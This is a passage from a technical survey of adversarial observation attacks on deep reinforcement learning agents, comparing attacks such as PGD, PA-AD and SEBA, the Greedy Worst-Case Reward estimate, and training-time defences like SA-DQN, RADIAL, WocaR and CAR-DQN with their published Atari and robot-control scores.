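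The critic has to be trained on altered frames. In tests by Huang, Jin and colleagues, the attack cut a simulated walking robot's score to 36 with a critic trained this way, but only to 118 with one trained on unaltered frames. A critic trained only on unaltered frames may assign a low value to an altered frame even if the victim still acts well on it. Training on altered frames bases the critic's estimates on the rewards the victim actually earned after seeing them.

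SEBA cut the Freeway score from 34 to 10 and the Alien score from 8,858 to 982. Only PA-AD did more damage in SEBA's tests, but the older attacks look suspiciously weak in them. KL left the Rainbow agent with 15 points in Pong at a budget of 8/255, the same score it left Sun and colleagues' DQN at a budget 157 times smaller. The setup of the KL attack is at least as likely an explanation as Rainbow being harder to attack than a DQN, since Hussenot and colleagues more than halved a Rainbow agent's score with a far smaller budget. SEBA's lead over KL may therefore be overstated.

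Papers also use the name PA-AD for different attacks. In Sun and colleagues' version, the actor computes a gradient through the victim at every frame. Huang, Jin and colleagues list PA-AD as making no victim queries at attack time, and in their robot experiments they gave it the same generator design as SEBA. *CIVA* describes PA-AD as a policy that outputs the pixel changes directly, which is closer to SA-RL. These differences may partly explain why PA-AD left DreamerV3 with 17 points in Pong at a perturbation budget of 24/255, although it had reduced a DQN to −21 at 0.0002.

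On Breakout, He et al. found that FGSM did more damage than PA-AD to all four of their agents, whereas Sun et al. found the reverse for their A2C agent, which scored 86 under FGSM and 44 under PA-AD. The two groups used different budgets and victims, and He et al. limited the $\ell_2$ size of the perturbation. Under AAT, every agent in He et al. scored between 6 and 8. TSGE, which uses a learned deception policy, matched AAT on the DQN, which scored 6.4, but the PPO agent scored 34 under TSGE.

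AAT's lead over FGSM was larger when the attacker had only a substitute network. The agent then scored between 118 and 130 points under FGSM and between 20 and 28 under AAT. AAT differs from FGSM in its objective, its training data and its use of past frames, so both results compare whole attack systems rather than objectives alone. The Carlini–Wagner results have a similar problem because they come from EDGE, which also selects the frames to attack.

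The listings for MAD and DAPGD in *CIVA* differ only in the distance they maximise. This makes them the closest published comparison of KL and Bhattacharyya distances on an Atari game, with scores of 7 for KL and 19 for Bhattacharyya. The doubts about how the searches started, and about the five games behind each average, apply here too.

*CIVA* also measures how far each attack shifts the agent's action probabilities. On a simulated walking task, a larger shift did not always mean a larger loss of reward. PA-AD caused the largest shift, an average KL divergence of 1.35, but lowered the reward by only 17 per cent, while CIVA lowered it by 26 per cent with a divergence of 1.13. MAD and DAPGD had almost equal divergences, 0.75 and 0.78, but MAD lowered the reward by less than 2 per cent and DAPGD by 19 per cent.

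In Crafter, a survival game, DAPGD produced a divergence of 1.96 and lowered the score by 10 per cent, while CIVA produced a divergence of 0.33 and lowered it by 30 per cent. In Pong, however, the two attacks with the largest divergences also did the most damage. Divergence is therefore a poor substitute for the score when comparing attacks.

### Greedy Worst-Case Reward

A high score under attack may mean that the agent is robust or that the attack is weak. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* introduced Greedy Worst-Case Reward (GWC), which doesn't require running any particular attack. It uses bounds on the network's outputs to identify the mistakes an attacker might be able to cause, then makes the agent commit the worst of them.

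One way to obtain such limits is to start with the range of values that the budget permits for each pixel. Interval arithmetic then gives a range for each unit in the first layer, then for each unit in the next, and so on up to the Q-values. With these ranges, each step of GWC runs as follows:

1. Find the lowest and highest value that each action could have on any permitted frame.
2. Take the highest of the lower limits, and rule out every action whose upper limit falls below it.
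3. Of the actions that remain, take the one with the lowest Q-value on the unaltered frame.
4. Add the reward to the total and continue from the new state.

Here is an invented step with four actions:

| Action | Q-value on the true frame | Lower limit | Upper limit | Still possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.4 | Yes |
| B | 2.8 | 2.3 | 3.3 | Yes |
| C | 0.5 | −0.4 | 2.7 | Yes |
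| D | 0.0 | −0.8 | 1.5 | No |

The highest lower limit is 2.6, so D is ruled out and GWC makes the agent take C. But A might reach its lower limit on one altered frame and C its upper limit on a different one. An attacker needs both on the same frame, and such a frame may not exist. GWC can therefore count mistakes that no attack could cause, which makes the estimate too low.

The greedy choice can also make the estimate too high because, as in the game with two doors, the action with the lowest Q-value may not lead to the lowest final score. The paper's exhaustive version, Absolute Worst-Case Reward, tries every sequence of possible actions. If the agent and the game are deterministic, its result is never above the true worst case. But three possible actions at each of 80 steps give about $10^{38}$ sequences to try, while GWC plays through the game only once.

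The paper compared the two on the first 80 steps of Freeway by checking whether a defended DQN still earned its first point. Their results matched in every game at three budgets. At two other budgets, they matched in 37 of 40 games, and GWC's result was too optimistic in the other three. This is encouraging, but the test covers only a short part of one simple game and an agent whose training deliberately narrows the ranges.

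On ordinary networks the ranges are much wider, because interval arithmetic lets every unit take its extreme value independently. If the ranges are wide enough, they exclude no action, and GWC measures the score of an agent that always takes the action it rates lowest. In that case, a very low GWC for an undefended agent is not evidence that an attack could produce that score.

The same paper reports the action certification rate, the share of steps on which the limits prove that no permitted change can alter the action. The rate counts every step equally, even though a single changed action early in a game can lead to a very different outcome.

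### The A3C agent that withstood PGD

The difference between an attack's result and GWC is largest for an undefended A3C agent in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*. The paper attacked every frame with ten steps of untargeted PGD, and averaged 20 games:

| Game | Agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | GWC at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.9 | −21.0 |
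| Pong | A3C | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −17.9 | −21.0 |
| BankHeist | DQN | 1,325.5 | 29.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BankHeist | A3C | 1,109.0 | 1,102.5 | 534.5 | 115.0 | 0.5 |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | A3C | 34,420 | 31,040 | 3,025 | 350 | 0 |

The paper offers two explanations. A3C's training involves more randomness, so the agent may have learned to recover from an occasional odd action. Its network also contains max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small block, so they may ignore many small changes.

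Sun and colleagues' results suggest that randomness in training is not a sufficient explanation. A2C trains much like A3C, but one FGSM step with a budget of 0.0005, an eighth of 1/255, cut their A2C agent's Pong score from 20 to −4. Their network used the standard Atari convolutional layers without max-pooling, which fits the second explanation. However, their agent also saw four frames instead of one and sampled its actions during the test. Training an A3C agent without pooling and a DQN with it would be a cleaner test.

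PPO agents in the same paper were also fairly robust on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. At 1/255 they lost 15 to 24 per cent of their score on their training levels. They used IMPALA-CNN, a larger network that includes max-pooling, so it is unclear how much of their robustness came from the network and how much from the training algorithm.

A third possibility is that the attack was too weak. On BankHeist, Sun and colleagues attacked an undefended A2C agent that normally scored 1,228. At 1/255, cross-entropy reduced its score to 972 and KL to 1,095, so it looked fairly robust, but PA-AD reduced its score to 436. The A3C agent may be similarly vulnerable to a stronger attack. A saturated softmax could also have made PGD's gradients less useful, and repeating the test with a margin loss would help check this.

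*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* calls untargeted PGD weak because the attack only tries to change the agent's action and sometimes raises its score. The reasoning is sound, but the increases the paper cites are small. One defended agent's score rose from 33.2 to 33.4 on Freeway, and another's rose from 6.59 to 6.83 on the ProcGen game Jumper. Both differences are about the size of their standard errors, so chance could explain them. The A2C result on BankHeist is much better evidence that an untargeted attack can miss a serious weakness.

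### Time and gradients per frame

Atari games run at 60 frames per second. An agent that acts on every fourth frame therefore leaves an attacker about 67 milliseconds per decision. FGSM needs one gradient in that time, and the PGD attacks in these papers need ten to thirty. He and colleagues measured the average time to produce one altered observation, in milliseconds:

| Attack | Pong | Breakout | Seaquest |
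|---|---|---|---|
| AAT | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| FGSM | 5.3 | 8.4 | 4.3 |
| Timing rule of Kos and Song | 8.5 | 13.7 | 7.2 |
| Timing rule of Lin and colleagues | 13.4 | 9.8 | 5.5 |
| EDGE, with Carlini–Wagner | 12.8 | 16.6 | 9.4 |
| AdvRL-GAN | 14.2 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

All six are fast enough to attack a game in real time. AAT is the fastest because it produces each change in a single pass through its network. FGSM is slower, which He and colleagues attribute to computing gradients over several steps, although standard FGSM takes only one. A one-step attack might be about as fast as AAT.

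AdvRL-GAN also uses a generator network, but it took longer than FGSM because it has to rebuild the whole frame. The Carlini–Wagner attack took only 2.4 times as long as FGSM on Pong, which is surprisingly short for a method that normally runs a long search for the smallest change. The search probably took few steps.

*CIVA* reports that searching for 32 coefficients instead of 12,288 pixel values makes its attack about ten times faster than full-pixel PGD. This speedup is hard to explain given the attack's equations. Each of its eight steps computes a gradient for all the pixels, then converts it into a gradient for the 32 coefficients. The passes through the victim's network therefore take as much computation as in eight-step full-pixel PGD, and the conversion adds a little more.

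Reusing one change on every frame takes the least computation. UAP-RL, another attack in *CIVA*'s comparison, computes this change in advance and needs no further gradients. It caused a 23 per cent drop on the walking task, close to CIVA's 26 per cent, but the Pong agent still scored 18 points.

### Training and queries

Learned attacks do much of their work before the game. In Huang, Jin and colleagues' Atari tests, PA-AD and SA-RL each used 2 million steps in the real game and 2 million victim queries. SEBA used 80,000 real steps and 400,000 queries, which is 1/25 of the steps and one fifth of the queries. SEBA makes five queries per real step because each real step comes with four imagined ones, and the attacker has to query the victim for an action in all five.

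This reduction in steps comes from the world model. On the robot tasks, removing it raised the number of real steps from 160,000 to 800,000 and left the attack about as strong. The counts exclude the computation needed to train the world model, which may matter more than the number of game steps when the game takes little computation to run, as an Atari emulator does.

The comparison also doesn't show how much damage PA-AD would do after only 80,000 steps. It may do a fair amount, because Sun and colleagues found that PA-AD lowered a simulated robot's score even at the start of its training, when its director was untrained but its actor could still do damage. For their own Atari results, they trained the adversaries for 5 million frames against DQNs and 10 million against A2C agents.

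Black-box attacks that search anew on every frame need no training, but they use many queries. On the robot tasks, Square Attack used 202 queries per step and SimBA, another random search, used 400. Over 1,000 steps, SimBA would need 400,000 queries, while SEBA used the same number for its whole Atari training and needs none after that.

AAT's low running time depends on a large set of recordings. He and colleagues tested it with three kinds of recordings, using 20,000 of each. AAT reduced a Seaquest DQN's score from 2,385 points to 360 with recordings in which FGSM had cut the score by more than 80 per cent, but only to 2,326 with recordings of random attacks. An attacker therefore needs a reasonably effective attack before AAT can improve on it.

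If each recording covers 1,000 steps, making 20,000 of them with FGSM takes about 24 hours at the Seaquest speed. AAT then saves 1.9 milliseconds per frame, so it would have to alter about 45 million frames to save as much time as the recordings took.

Finding good settings can multiply the amount of training an attack needs. On their simulated robots, Sun and colleagues report the strongest of 50 trained PA-AD adversaries. They also tried 216 combinations of settings for SA-RL and PA-AD on a walking robot. Only one SA-RL combination brought the score below 2,000, while about a fifth of the PA-AD combinations did. The usual counts of training steps cover only one adversary, so they understate the total when an attacker has to train dozens to find a strong one.

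## Defences built into training

An attacker keeps the agent's network fixed and searches for the change to a frame that makes a loss as large as possible. A defender can put the same loss into training, where the network's weights $\theta$ can still change, and adjust them to keep that largest value low:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta)+\kappa\sum_s\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L_{\mathrm{attack}}(s+\delta;\theta)$$

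$L_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the agent's ordinary training loss, and $\kappa$ is the weight on the penalty. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls defences of this form regularization-based. Other defences keep the same loss but change the training data by attacking the agent during training.

### Training on altered frames

The first defence of this kind was to train the agent while it was under attack. Kos and Song tried this on Pong in 2017, using FGSM as the attack. According to Zhang and colleagues, a later attempt by Behzadan and Munir raised a DQN's Pong score under attack from −21 to −5, which is still a clear loss.

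Zhang and colleagues got worse results when they attacked half of the training frames. Under ten-step untargeted PGD at 1/255, their agents scored −21 in Pong, 0 in Freeway, 9 in BankHeist and 14 in RoadRunner. Even without an attack, the agents averaged only 10 points in Pong, where an ordinary DQN scores 21, and 22,944 in RoadRunner, about half the usual score. One likely reason is that an agent gets few rewards to learn from when it loses nearly every game under attack.

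A more elaborate version, ATLA, alternates between training the agent and training a learned adversary against it. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes that ATLA struggles with inputs as large as Atari frames, and that PA-AD can handle them because it splits the work between a director and an actor. However, neither ATLA nor its PA-AD version has a DQN implementation, because alternating training is resource-intensive for a DQN, as *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) explains. The main defences for DQNs add a term to the loss instead.

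### Interval bounds on a network's outputs

To compute the maximum in the penalty, the defender has to solve the attacker's search problem for every frame in every training batch. PGD approximates this maximum but may underestimate it, in which case the penalty misses the worst change. Interval bounds can overestimate the maximum, but they give a value that no permitted change can exceed.

Take one neuron with inputs 0.5 and 0.2, weights 2 and −3, and a bias of 0.1. It computes $z=2\times0.5-3\times0.2+0.1=0.5$, then outputs $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If each input can change by up to $\varepsilon=0.1$, $z$ is highest when the first input rises and the second falls, and lowest when they do the opposite:

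$$w\cdot x+b\;\pm\;\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|\;=\;0.5\pm0.1\times(2+3)$$

So $z$ and the output both lie between 0 and 1. The next layer starts from these ranges. To find a unit's upper limit there, the calculation multiplies each positive weight by its input's upper limit and each negative weight by its input's lower limit.

The limits are exact for this single neuron but become loose across layers, because the calculation treats each unit as if it could reach its limit independently of the others. Suppose two Q-values both depend on the neuron's output $h$, with $Q(\text{up})=2+h$ and $Q(\text{down})=1.5+h$. "Up" leads by 0.5 on every frame. But the calculated ranges, 2 to 3 for "up" and 1.5 to 2.5 for "down", overlap, so the bounds can't rule out a switch to "down". Training with such bounds in the loss therefore has to make the network easy to bound, in addition to making it hard to attack.

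### Keeping the preferred action ahead

SA-DQN, the state-adversarial DQN of Zhang and colleagues, turns the margin loss $M$ into a penalty:

$$\sum_s\max\Big\{\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}M(s+\delta),\;-c\Big\}$$

The penalty stops affecting training once the preferred action leads by at least $c$ on every permitted frame. The theorem that relates an attack's damage to the shift in the action probabilities justifies this penalty, because a DQN can keep that shift at zero only if its top action never changes. Zhang and colleagues trained one version with PGD inside the penalty and another with convex relaxation, a family of bounding methods that includes interval bounds and some tighter but slower ones.

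*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* criticises SA-DQN's fixed margin, which it gives as 1. Many Q-values differ by much less than that. To create a gap of 1, the network has to raise the highest value and lower the others, which makes its estimates wrong. On a sample game of Freeway, SA-DQN's Q-values were consistently too high.

The paper's own method, RADIAL, penalises overlap between the ranges of different actions, and weights each overlap by the cost of the mistake. If $a$ is the action the agent took and $D_y=\max(0,\,Q(s,a)-Q(s,y))$ is the cost of taking $y$ instead, the penalty is

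$$\sum_y D_y\cdot\max\Big(0,\;\overline Q(s,y)-\underline Q(s,a)+\tfrac12D_y\Big)$$

where $\overline Q$ and $\underline Q$ are the upper and lower limits over all permitted frames. The term $\frac12D_y$ asks for some space between the ranges, in proportion to the true difference.

The earlier Pong values show how differently the two penalties behave. Assume that every Q-value can move by 0.3 in either direction.

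| Moment | Q(up), Q(stay), Q(down) | SA-DQN penalty above its floor, $c=1$ | RADIAL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball far away | 0.62, 0.61, 0.60 | 1.59 | 0.018 |
| Ball about to arrive | 0.90, −0.20, −0.95 | 0.50 | 0.055 |

SA-DQN's penalty is about three times larger when the choice of action hardly matters than when it does, whereas RADIAL's is smaller by about the same factor. The two penalties differ in the same way as a margin attack and an attack that accounts for how bad the induced action is.

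RADIAL also avoids part of the looseness in the bounds. Its agents use a duelling network, which computes each Q-value as the state's value plus the action's advantage, and RADIAL bounds only the advantages. A change that raises or lowers every Q-value together, as $h$ did above, therefore creates no overlap if it acts through the state's value.

The factor of ½ turns out to matter a lot. The paper tried other coefficients on RoadRunner, with these scores under untargeted PGD:

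| Coefficient | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20,385 | 15,135 | 10,795 | 11,220 |
| 0.5 | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |
| 0.75 | 4,870 | 4,870 | 4,870 | 4,870 |

A coefficient of 1 would require ranges of zero width, and 0.75 already seems too strict. The paper suggests that the agent collapsed into a simple way of playing. Its score is the same in every column, so it would look like the most robust of the three if judged only by the drop under attack. BankHeist was less sensitive, with scores of 1,114, 1,183 and 896 at 5/255, in the same order.

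### Learning what actions are worth under attack

SA-DQN and RADIAL try to stop an attacker from changing the agent's action, but they don't ask what would happen if the attacker succeeded. WocaR, which *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* introduced, estimates this with a second set of action values. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, write its training target as

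$$y=r+\gamma\min_{\hat a\in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')}Q_{\mathrm{worst}}(s',\hat a)$$

where $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')$ contains the actions that an attacker could induce in the next state. Bounds on the network's outputs supply this set, so training needs no attacker. The agent then learns from a mixture of the ordinary and worst-case values.

In the game with two doors, the ordinary values were 10 for left and 8 for right, and the values under continued attack were 0 and 6. With a weight of $w$ on the worst case, the agent rates left at $10(1-w)$ and right at $8-2w$, so it chooses right if $w$ is above 0.25. It then scores 2 points fewer in ordinary play and 6 more under attack. SA-DQN's penalty does not steer the agent towards the right door, because it only protects whichever action the agent already ranks first.

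As with Greedy Worst-Case Reward, loose bounds make WocaR's estimates too pessimistic.

### The largest error instead of the average

CAR-DQN, the consistent adversarial robust DQN, starts from a different diagnosis. A DQN learns by reducing its Bellman error, the gap between its estimate for an action and the estimate implied by the reward and the next state:

$$e(s,a)=\Big|r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big|$$

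Ordinary training reduces the average of this error over the frames the agent meets. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that the average is the wrong target. An error of 2 on one frame in 10,000 adds only 0.0002 to the average, but an attacker can search for that frame. They construct a game in which Q-values can be arbitrarily accurate on average while nearly every state has a misleading frame within the attacker's budget. If the largest error is small, only a narrow band of states in that game has such a frame.

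The largest error matters because it determines how large a lead guarantees that the best action ranks first. Suppose no Q-value is off by more than $d$, and the truly best action leads by more than $2d$ on every permitted frame. The estimate for that action can be at most $d$ too low and a rival's at most $d$ too high, so no permitted frame reverses their order. This condition is hard to meet. On Seaquest the average lead was about 0.04, which would require errors below 0.02 when the state values average 15. A largest Bellman error of $e$ guarantees only that $d$ is at most $e/(1-\gamma)$, or $100e$ when $\gamma=0.99$.

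The argument also requires the best action to be the same for the true frame and for every permitted alteration of it. This is plausible on Atari when each pixel can change by at most 1/255, because changes that small cannot move the ball in the frame. Under this assumption, Li and colleagues prove that the best policy for ordinary play is also the best under attack.

Training can't compute the largest error over all possible frames, so CAR-DQN approximates it within each batch. For the $i$-th recorded step, it finds the largest error on any permitted alteration of the frame:

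$$e_i=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\Big|r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_i',a')-Q(s_i+\delta,a_i)\Big|$$

It then minimises a weighted sum of these errors, with weights proportional to $e^{e_i/\lambda}$. With errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0 and $\lambda=1$, the weights are 0.22, 0.24 and 0.54. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, only the largest error counts, and a very large $\lambda$ gives a plain average.

Li and colleagues tested the theory by training DQNs on the average error, the average squared error and the CAR-DQN loss. Under ten-step untargeted PGD at 1/255 on RoadRunner, the first two scored 0 and CAR-DQN 48,230. But CAR-DQN differs from them in two ways: it searches for the worst alteration of each frame, and it gives larger errors more weight. Their test of $\lambda$ helps to separate the two:

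| Loss | No attack | PGD, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on unaltered frames | 43,795 | 0 |
| Average of the worst-case errors, $\lambda=\infty$ | 40,890 | 36,760 |
| Weighted towards large errors, $\lambda=1$ | 49,500 | 48,230 |
| Only the largest error in the batch, $\lambda=0$ | 25,160 | 24,540 |

Searching over altered frames provides most of the protection. Weighting larger errors more heavily adds some more, but using only the largest error discards the rest of the batch and halves the score.

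### Scores on Atari games

Li and colleagues compared these defences in 2024 by training every agent from the same ordinary DQN. That DQN had trained for 6 million steps, and each agent trained for another 4.5 million while $\varepsilon$ rose to 1/255. Each table cell gives the score without an attack, then the score under ten-step untargeted PGD at 1/255. RADIAL's scores on Freeway and RoadRunner come from its own paper, and the scores in the last row come from the test of $\lambda$.

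| Agent | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN, PGD in training | 33.6 / 23.4 | 1,249 / 966 | 33,380 / 20,482 |
| SA-DQN, bounds in training | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1,236 / 1,232 | 46,372 / 44,960 |
| RADIAL | 33.2 / 33.4 | 1,342 / 1,342 | 44,495 / 44,445 |
| CAR-DQN, PGD in training | 34.0 / 33.7 | 1,307 / 1,243 | 49,700 / 43,286 |
| CAR-DQN, bounds in training | 33.3 / 33.2 | 1,350 / 1,348 | 49,500 / 48,230 |

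WocaR scored 1,315 and 1,312 on BankHeist, and all the defended agents won Pong 21 to 0 with or without the attack. Pong scores at this budget therefore no longer distinguish the defences, and BankHeist scores barely do. On the same hardware, training took about 27 hours for SA-DQN, 20 for WocaR, 14 for CAR-DQN and 12 for RADIAL.

The gap between SA-DQN and RADIAL is wider at larger perturbation budgets. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* used untargeted PGD at 5/255 to attack agents trained at 1/255. On Pong, SA-DQN's score fell to −19.8 while the RADIAL DQN's stayed at 21. On RoadRunner, SA-DQN scored 3,350 and the RADIAL DQN scored 23,820. An A3C agent trained with RADIAL's penalty scored higher than the RADIAL DQN on RoadRunner, with 31,545, but lower on BankHeist, with 712 against 1,183.

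### Do the rankings survive other attacks?

Almost all of these scores come from untargeted attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested SA-DQN with 10 and 50 steps of PGD, and the RADIAL paper used 10. Li and colleagues added MinBest, which is also untargeted. None of these losses measures how bad the induced action is or what happens later in the game.

If bounds prove that no permitted change can alter any of an agent's actions during a game, every attack within the budget fails, whatever its loss. SA-DQN reached that standard in Pong and Freeway with a budget of 1/255. On RoadRunner, however, the share of provably safe actions was 48 per cent in one test and 82 per cent in another. SA-DQN and RADIAL scored almost the same on that game under PGD, but Greedy Worst-Case Reward, a pessimistic estimate computed from bounds, was 0 for SA-DQN and 45,770 for RADIAL.

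Sun and colleagues attacked a defended DQN agent that plays RoadRunner. The worst-action loss had no effect on it, while PA-AD did far more damage than untargeted cross-entropy. The researchers tested too few defended agents to rank the defences.

The best evidence on how the defences rank comes from continuous control, where agents move simulated robots. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) tested PPO versions of SA, RADIAL and WocaR with six attacks, including Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD. Andam and colleagues (2026) tested the same three defences with 2,328 learned attackers per agent. The table gives each defence's lowest score under any attack. Both papers used attack budgets of 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for HalfCheetah.

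| Defence | Hopper, 2025 | Hopper, 2026 | Walker2d, 2025 | Walker2d, 2026 | HalfCheetah, 2025 | HalfCheetah, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 1,286 | 1,129 | 997 | 401 | 1,443 | 3,796 |
| RADIAL | 993 | 859 | 426 | 543 | 1,327 | 4,028 |
| WocaR | 1,171 | 596 | 1,064 | 185 | 2,270 | −89 |

WocaR was the strongest of the three defences on two robots in 2025 and the weakest on all three robots in 2026. The number of attackers may be one cause, but the agents also differed. The 2025 version of WocaR included an SA-style penalty, whereas Andam and colleagues tested each method without adding SA's penalty. Some of WocaR's earlier resistance may therefore have come from that penalty. Andam and colleagues also report that the published WocaR code omits the method's extra weight on states where a mistake matters more.

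Andam and colleagues trained PA-AD with 432 combinations of settings against each of six defences and picked out the strongest 5 per cent for each defence. These lists had little in common, so settings that defeat one defence may make another look robust, which is a good reason to test with so many attackers. The ranking of defences can also depend on how many attackers the average includes. On Walker2d, their own method did better than SA on average against the strongest 2 per cent of attackers, but SA did better when the average included more of them.

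### Changes that the training did not cover

Ezgi Korkmaz argues in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) that these defences protect against too narrow a set of changes. She found that even SA-DQN and RADIAL agents remain sensitive to changes in certain directions, which don't depend on the policy under attack. Her *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that certified adversarial training, which uses bounds, limits how well agents generalise.

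The first finding is unsurprising because every penalty above applies only within $\varepsilon$ of the training frames and doesn't limit how strongly the network responds to anything further away. Brightening the whole screen by ten grey levels would hardly bother a human player, but it is ten times the change these agents were trained for.

Defenders have mostly replied by limiting their claims. The RADIAL paper concedes that it covers one kind of robustness and warns that terms like "certified defence" may mislead non-experts. It suggests extending the bounds to changes in brightness or contrast. In the CAR-DQN paper, Li and colleagues cite Korkmaz's finding but test only norm-bounded attacks. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* likewise says that its results do not cover attacks outside the $\varepsilon$ limit.

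The RADIAL paper has some evidence against Korkmaz's result on generalisation. It trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of three ProcGen games, then tested them without an attack on levels they hadn't seen. RADIAL and ordinary agents scored the same on FruitBot (26.1) and almost the same on CoinRun (6.66 and 6.65), while RADIAL scored slightly lower on Jumper (3.85 against 4.22). This doesn't refute Korkmaz, because it tested agents on new levels rather than new kinds of visual change.

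More recent results support her concern about scope. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* altered every frame with an image-generating model, without a per-pixel limit. On BankHeist, its ordinary DQN scored 680 without an attack, while under attack SA-DQN scored 3, WocaR 6 and CAR-DQN 12. On RoadRunner, the ordinary DQN scored 13,500 without an attack, and the three defences scored 480, 120 and 1,100 under attack. Two defences that act while the agent plays did little better on either game. When the attack altered only a quarter of the frames, SA-DQN beat CAR-DQN on both games, so the ranking under PGD didn't hold here either.

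These attacks can change what a frame shows, so an agent may respond sensibly to a convincing picture of a different situation and still lose. The results show the limits of the defences without establishing that the networks overreact to irrelevant details.

### The cost in ordinary play

Robustness can conflict with ordinary performance in principle. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states and two buttons. One button earns a point in the first state, and the other earns a point in the remaining two. The attacker can make any state look like any other. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, an agent that always presses the correct button for the state it sees has a return of 100 without an attack and 0 with one. An agent that presses at random gets 50 in both cases. CAR-DQN's theory excludes this game because the attacker can make a state look like one where the other button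 is best.

On Atari at 1/255, the defences seem to reduce unattacked performance only slightly. SA-DQN with bounds loses about 4 points on Freeway, and CAR-DQN outscores the ordinary DQN on RoadRunner, although its 4.5 million extra training steps may explain some of that. Performance fell more on ProcGen's training levels, where RADIAL lowered the unattacked score from 8.3 to 7.1 on CoinRun and from 8.7 to 6.6 on Jumper.

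In continuous control, scores can drop severely. Li and colleagues compared ordinary PPO training with training against the strongest attack they could compute. Each cell gives the score without an attack, followed by the lowest score under six attacks.

| Robot | Ordinary training | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 |
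| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 |

Worst-case training cut ordinary scores by between 32 and 72 per cent. Li and colleagues hold that the best policy is the same with and without an attack, and attribute the drop to the path that training takes. The strongest attack sharply lowers the training score of any policy that is good but fragile. If every route from a poor, robust policy to a good, robust one passes through fragile policies, training stops at the poor one. In an example with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies got stuck this way.

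BARPO trains agents against a weaker attacker that maximises the KL divergence between action distributions, and keeps some of the ordinary training loss. Its agents scored 4,837 on HalfCheetah without an attack and 3,181 under the worst one. On Walker2d, the scores were 4,732 and 2,699. The KL attack had done no more damage than random noise to Zhang and colleagues' Walker2d agent, so a loss that makes a poor attack can still be useful for training.

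Andam and colleagues avoid playing against an attacker at all. Their method, Advis, reuses the games that the agent played in ordinary training and estimates what they would have returned under attack. Bounds on the network's outputs give a worst-case probability $\pi_{\mathrm{wc}}$ for each recorded action: the lowest possible for actions that turned out well and the highest possible for those that turned out badly. Importance sampling then weights each game by

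$$\rho=\prod_t\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{wc}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that played the game. If an attacker could cut the probability of a good action from 0.9 to 0.8 at each of ten steps, the weight would be $(0.8/0.9)^{10}$, or about 0.31. After 100 such steps it would be below 0.00001, which is why Advis works with short stretches of play and increases the budget gradually.

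Of the six defences, Advis scored highest under the worst attack on all three robots, but it did not score highest on any of them without an attack. On Hopper, Advis scored 1,569 under the worst attack, and SA, the next best, scored 1,129. Without an attack, Advis scored 2,600 and SA scored 3,555.

A third approach adjusts the attack's strength from moment to moment. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, compare the problem to crossing a narrow bridge. An agent can recover from a badly distorted view in an open field, but the same distortion on the bridge may make the task impossible and leave nothing to learn. Their attacker must therefore leave a share $\alpha$ of the return within reach:

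$$Q_{\text{attacked}}\;\ge\;Q_{\text{worst}}+\alpha\,(Q_{\text{normal}}-Q_{\text{worst}})$$

If the agent could earn a return of 100 normally and 20 under the strongest attack, $\alpha=0.6$ means at least 68 must remain achievable. A learned critic estimates the return for 40 possible attack strengths, and training aims for the largest strength that satisfies this condition.

Schott and colleagues compared training against fixed-strength, random-strength and adaptive attacks on HalfCheetah, using a continuous-action agent and $\ell_2$ limits on the attack. Agents trained against a fixed strength resisted that strength but did poorly against much weaker or stronger attacks. Training with random strengths gave broader protection. Agents trained against the adaptive attack with $\alpha=0.6$ did better than both other groups at every strength tested and also scored higher without an attack. These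 results come from one robot, with three training runs per setting, and the test attacks used the agent's critic rather than a learned adversary.

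## Defences applied while the agent plays

Some defences use an ordinary or nearly ordinary trained network and change the steps between the frame and the action. For example, the agent can clean each frame before the network processes it, or choose an action that would be acceptable in every state the frame might represent.

### Attacking the whole agent

These extra steps make an attack's failure harder to interpret. Suppose the agent applies a processing step $D$ and acts on $D(s+\delta)$. An attacker who computes the gradient through the network alone optimises $\delta$ for an agent without $D$.

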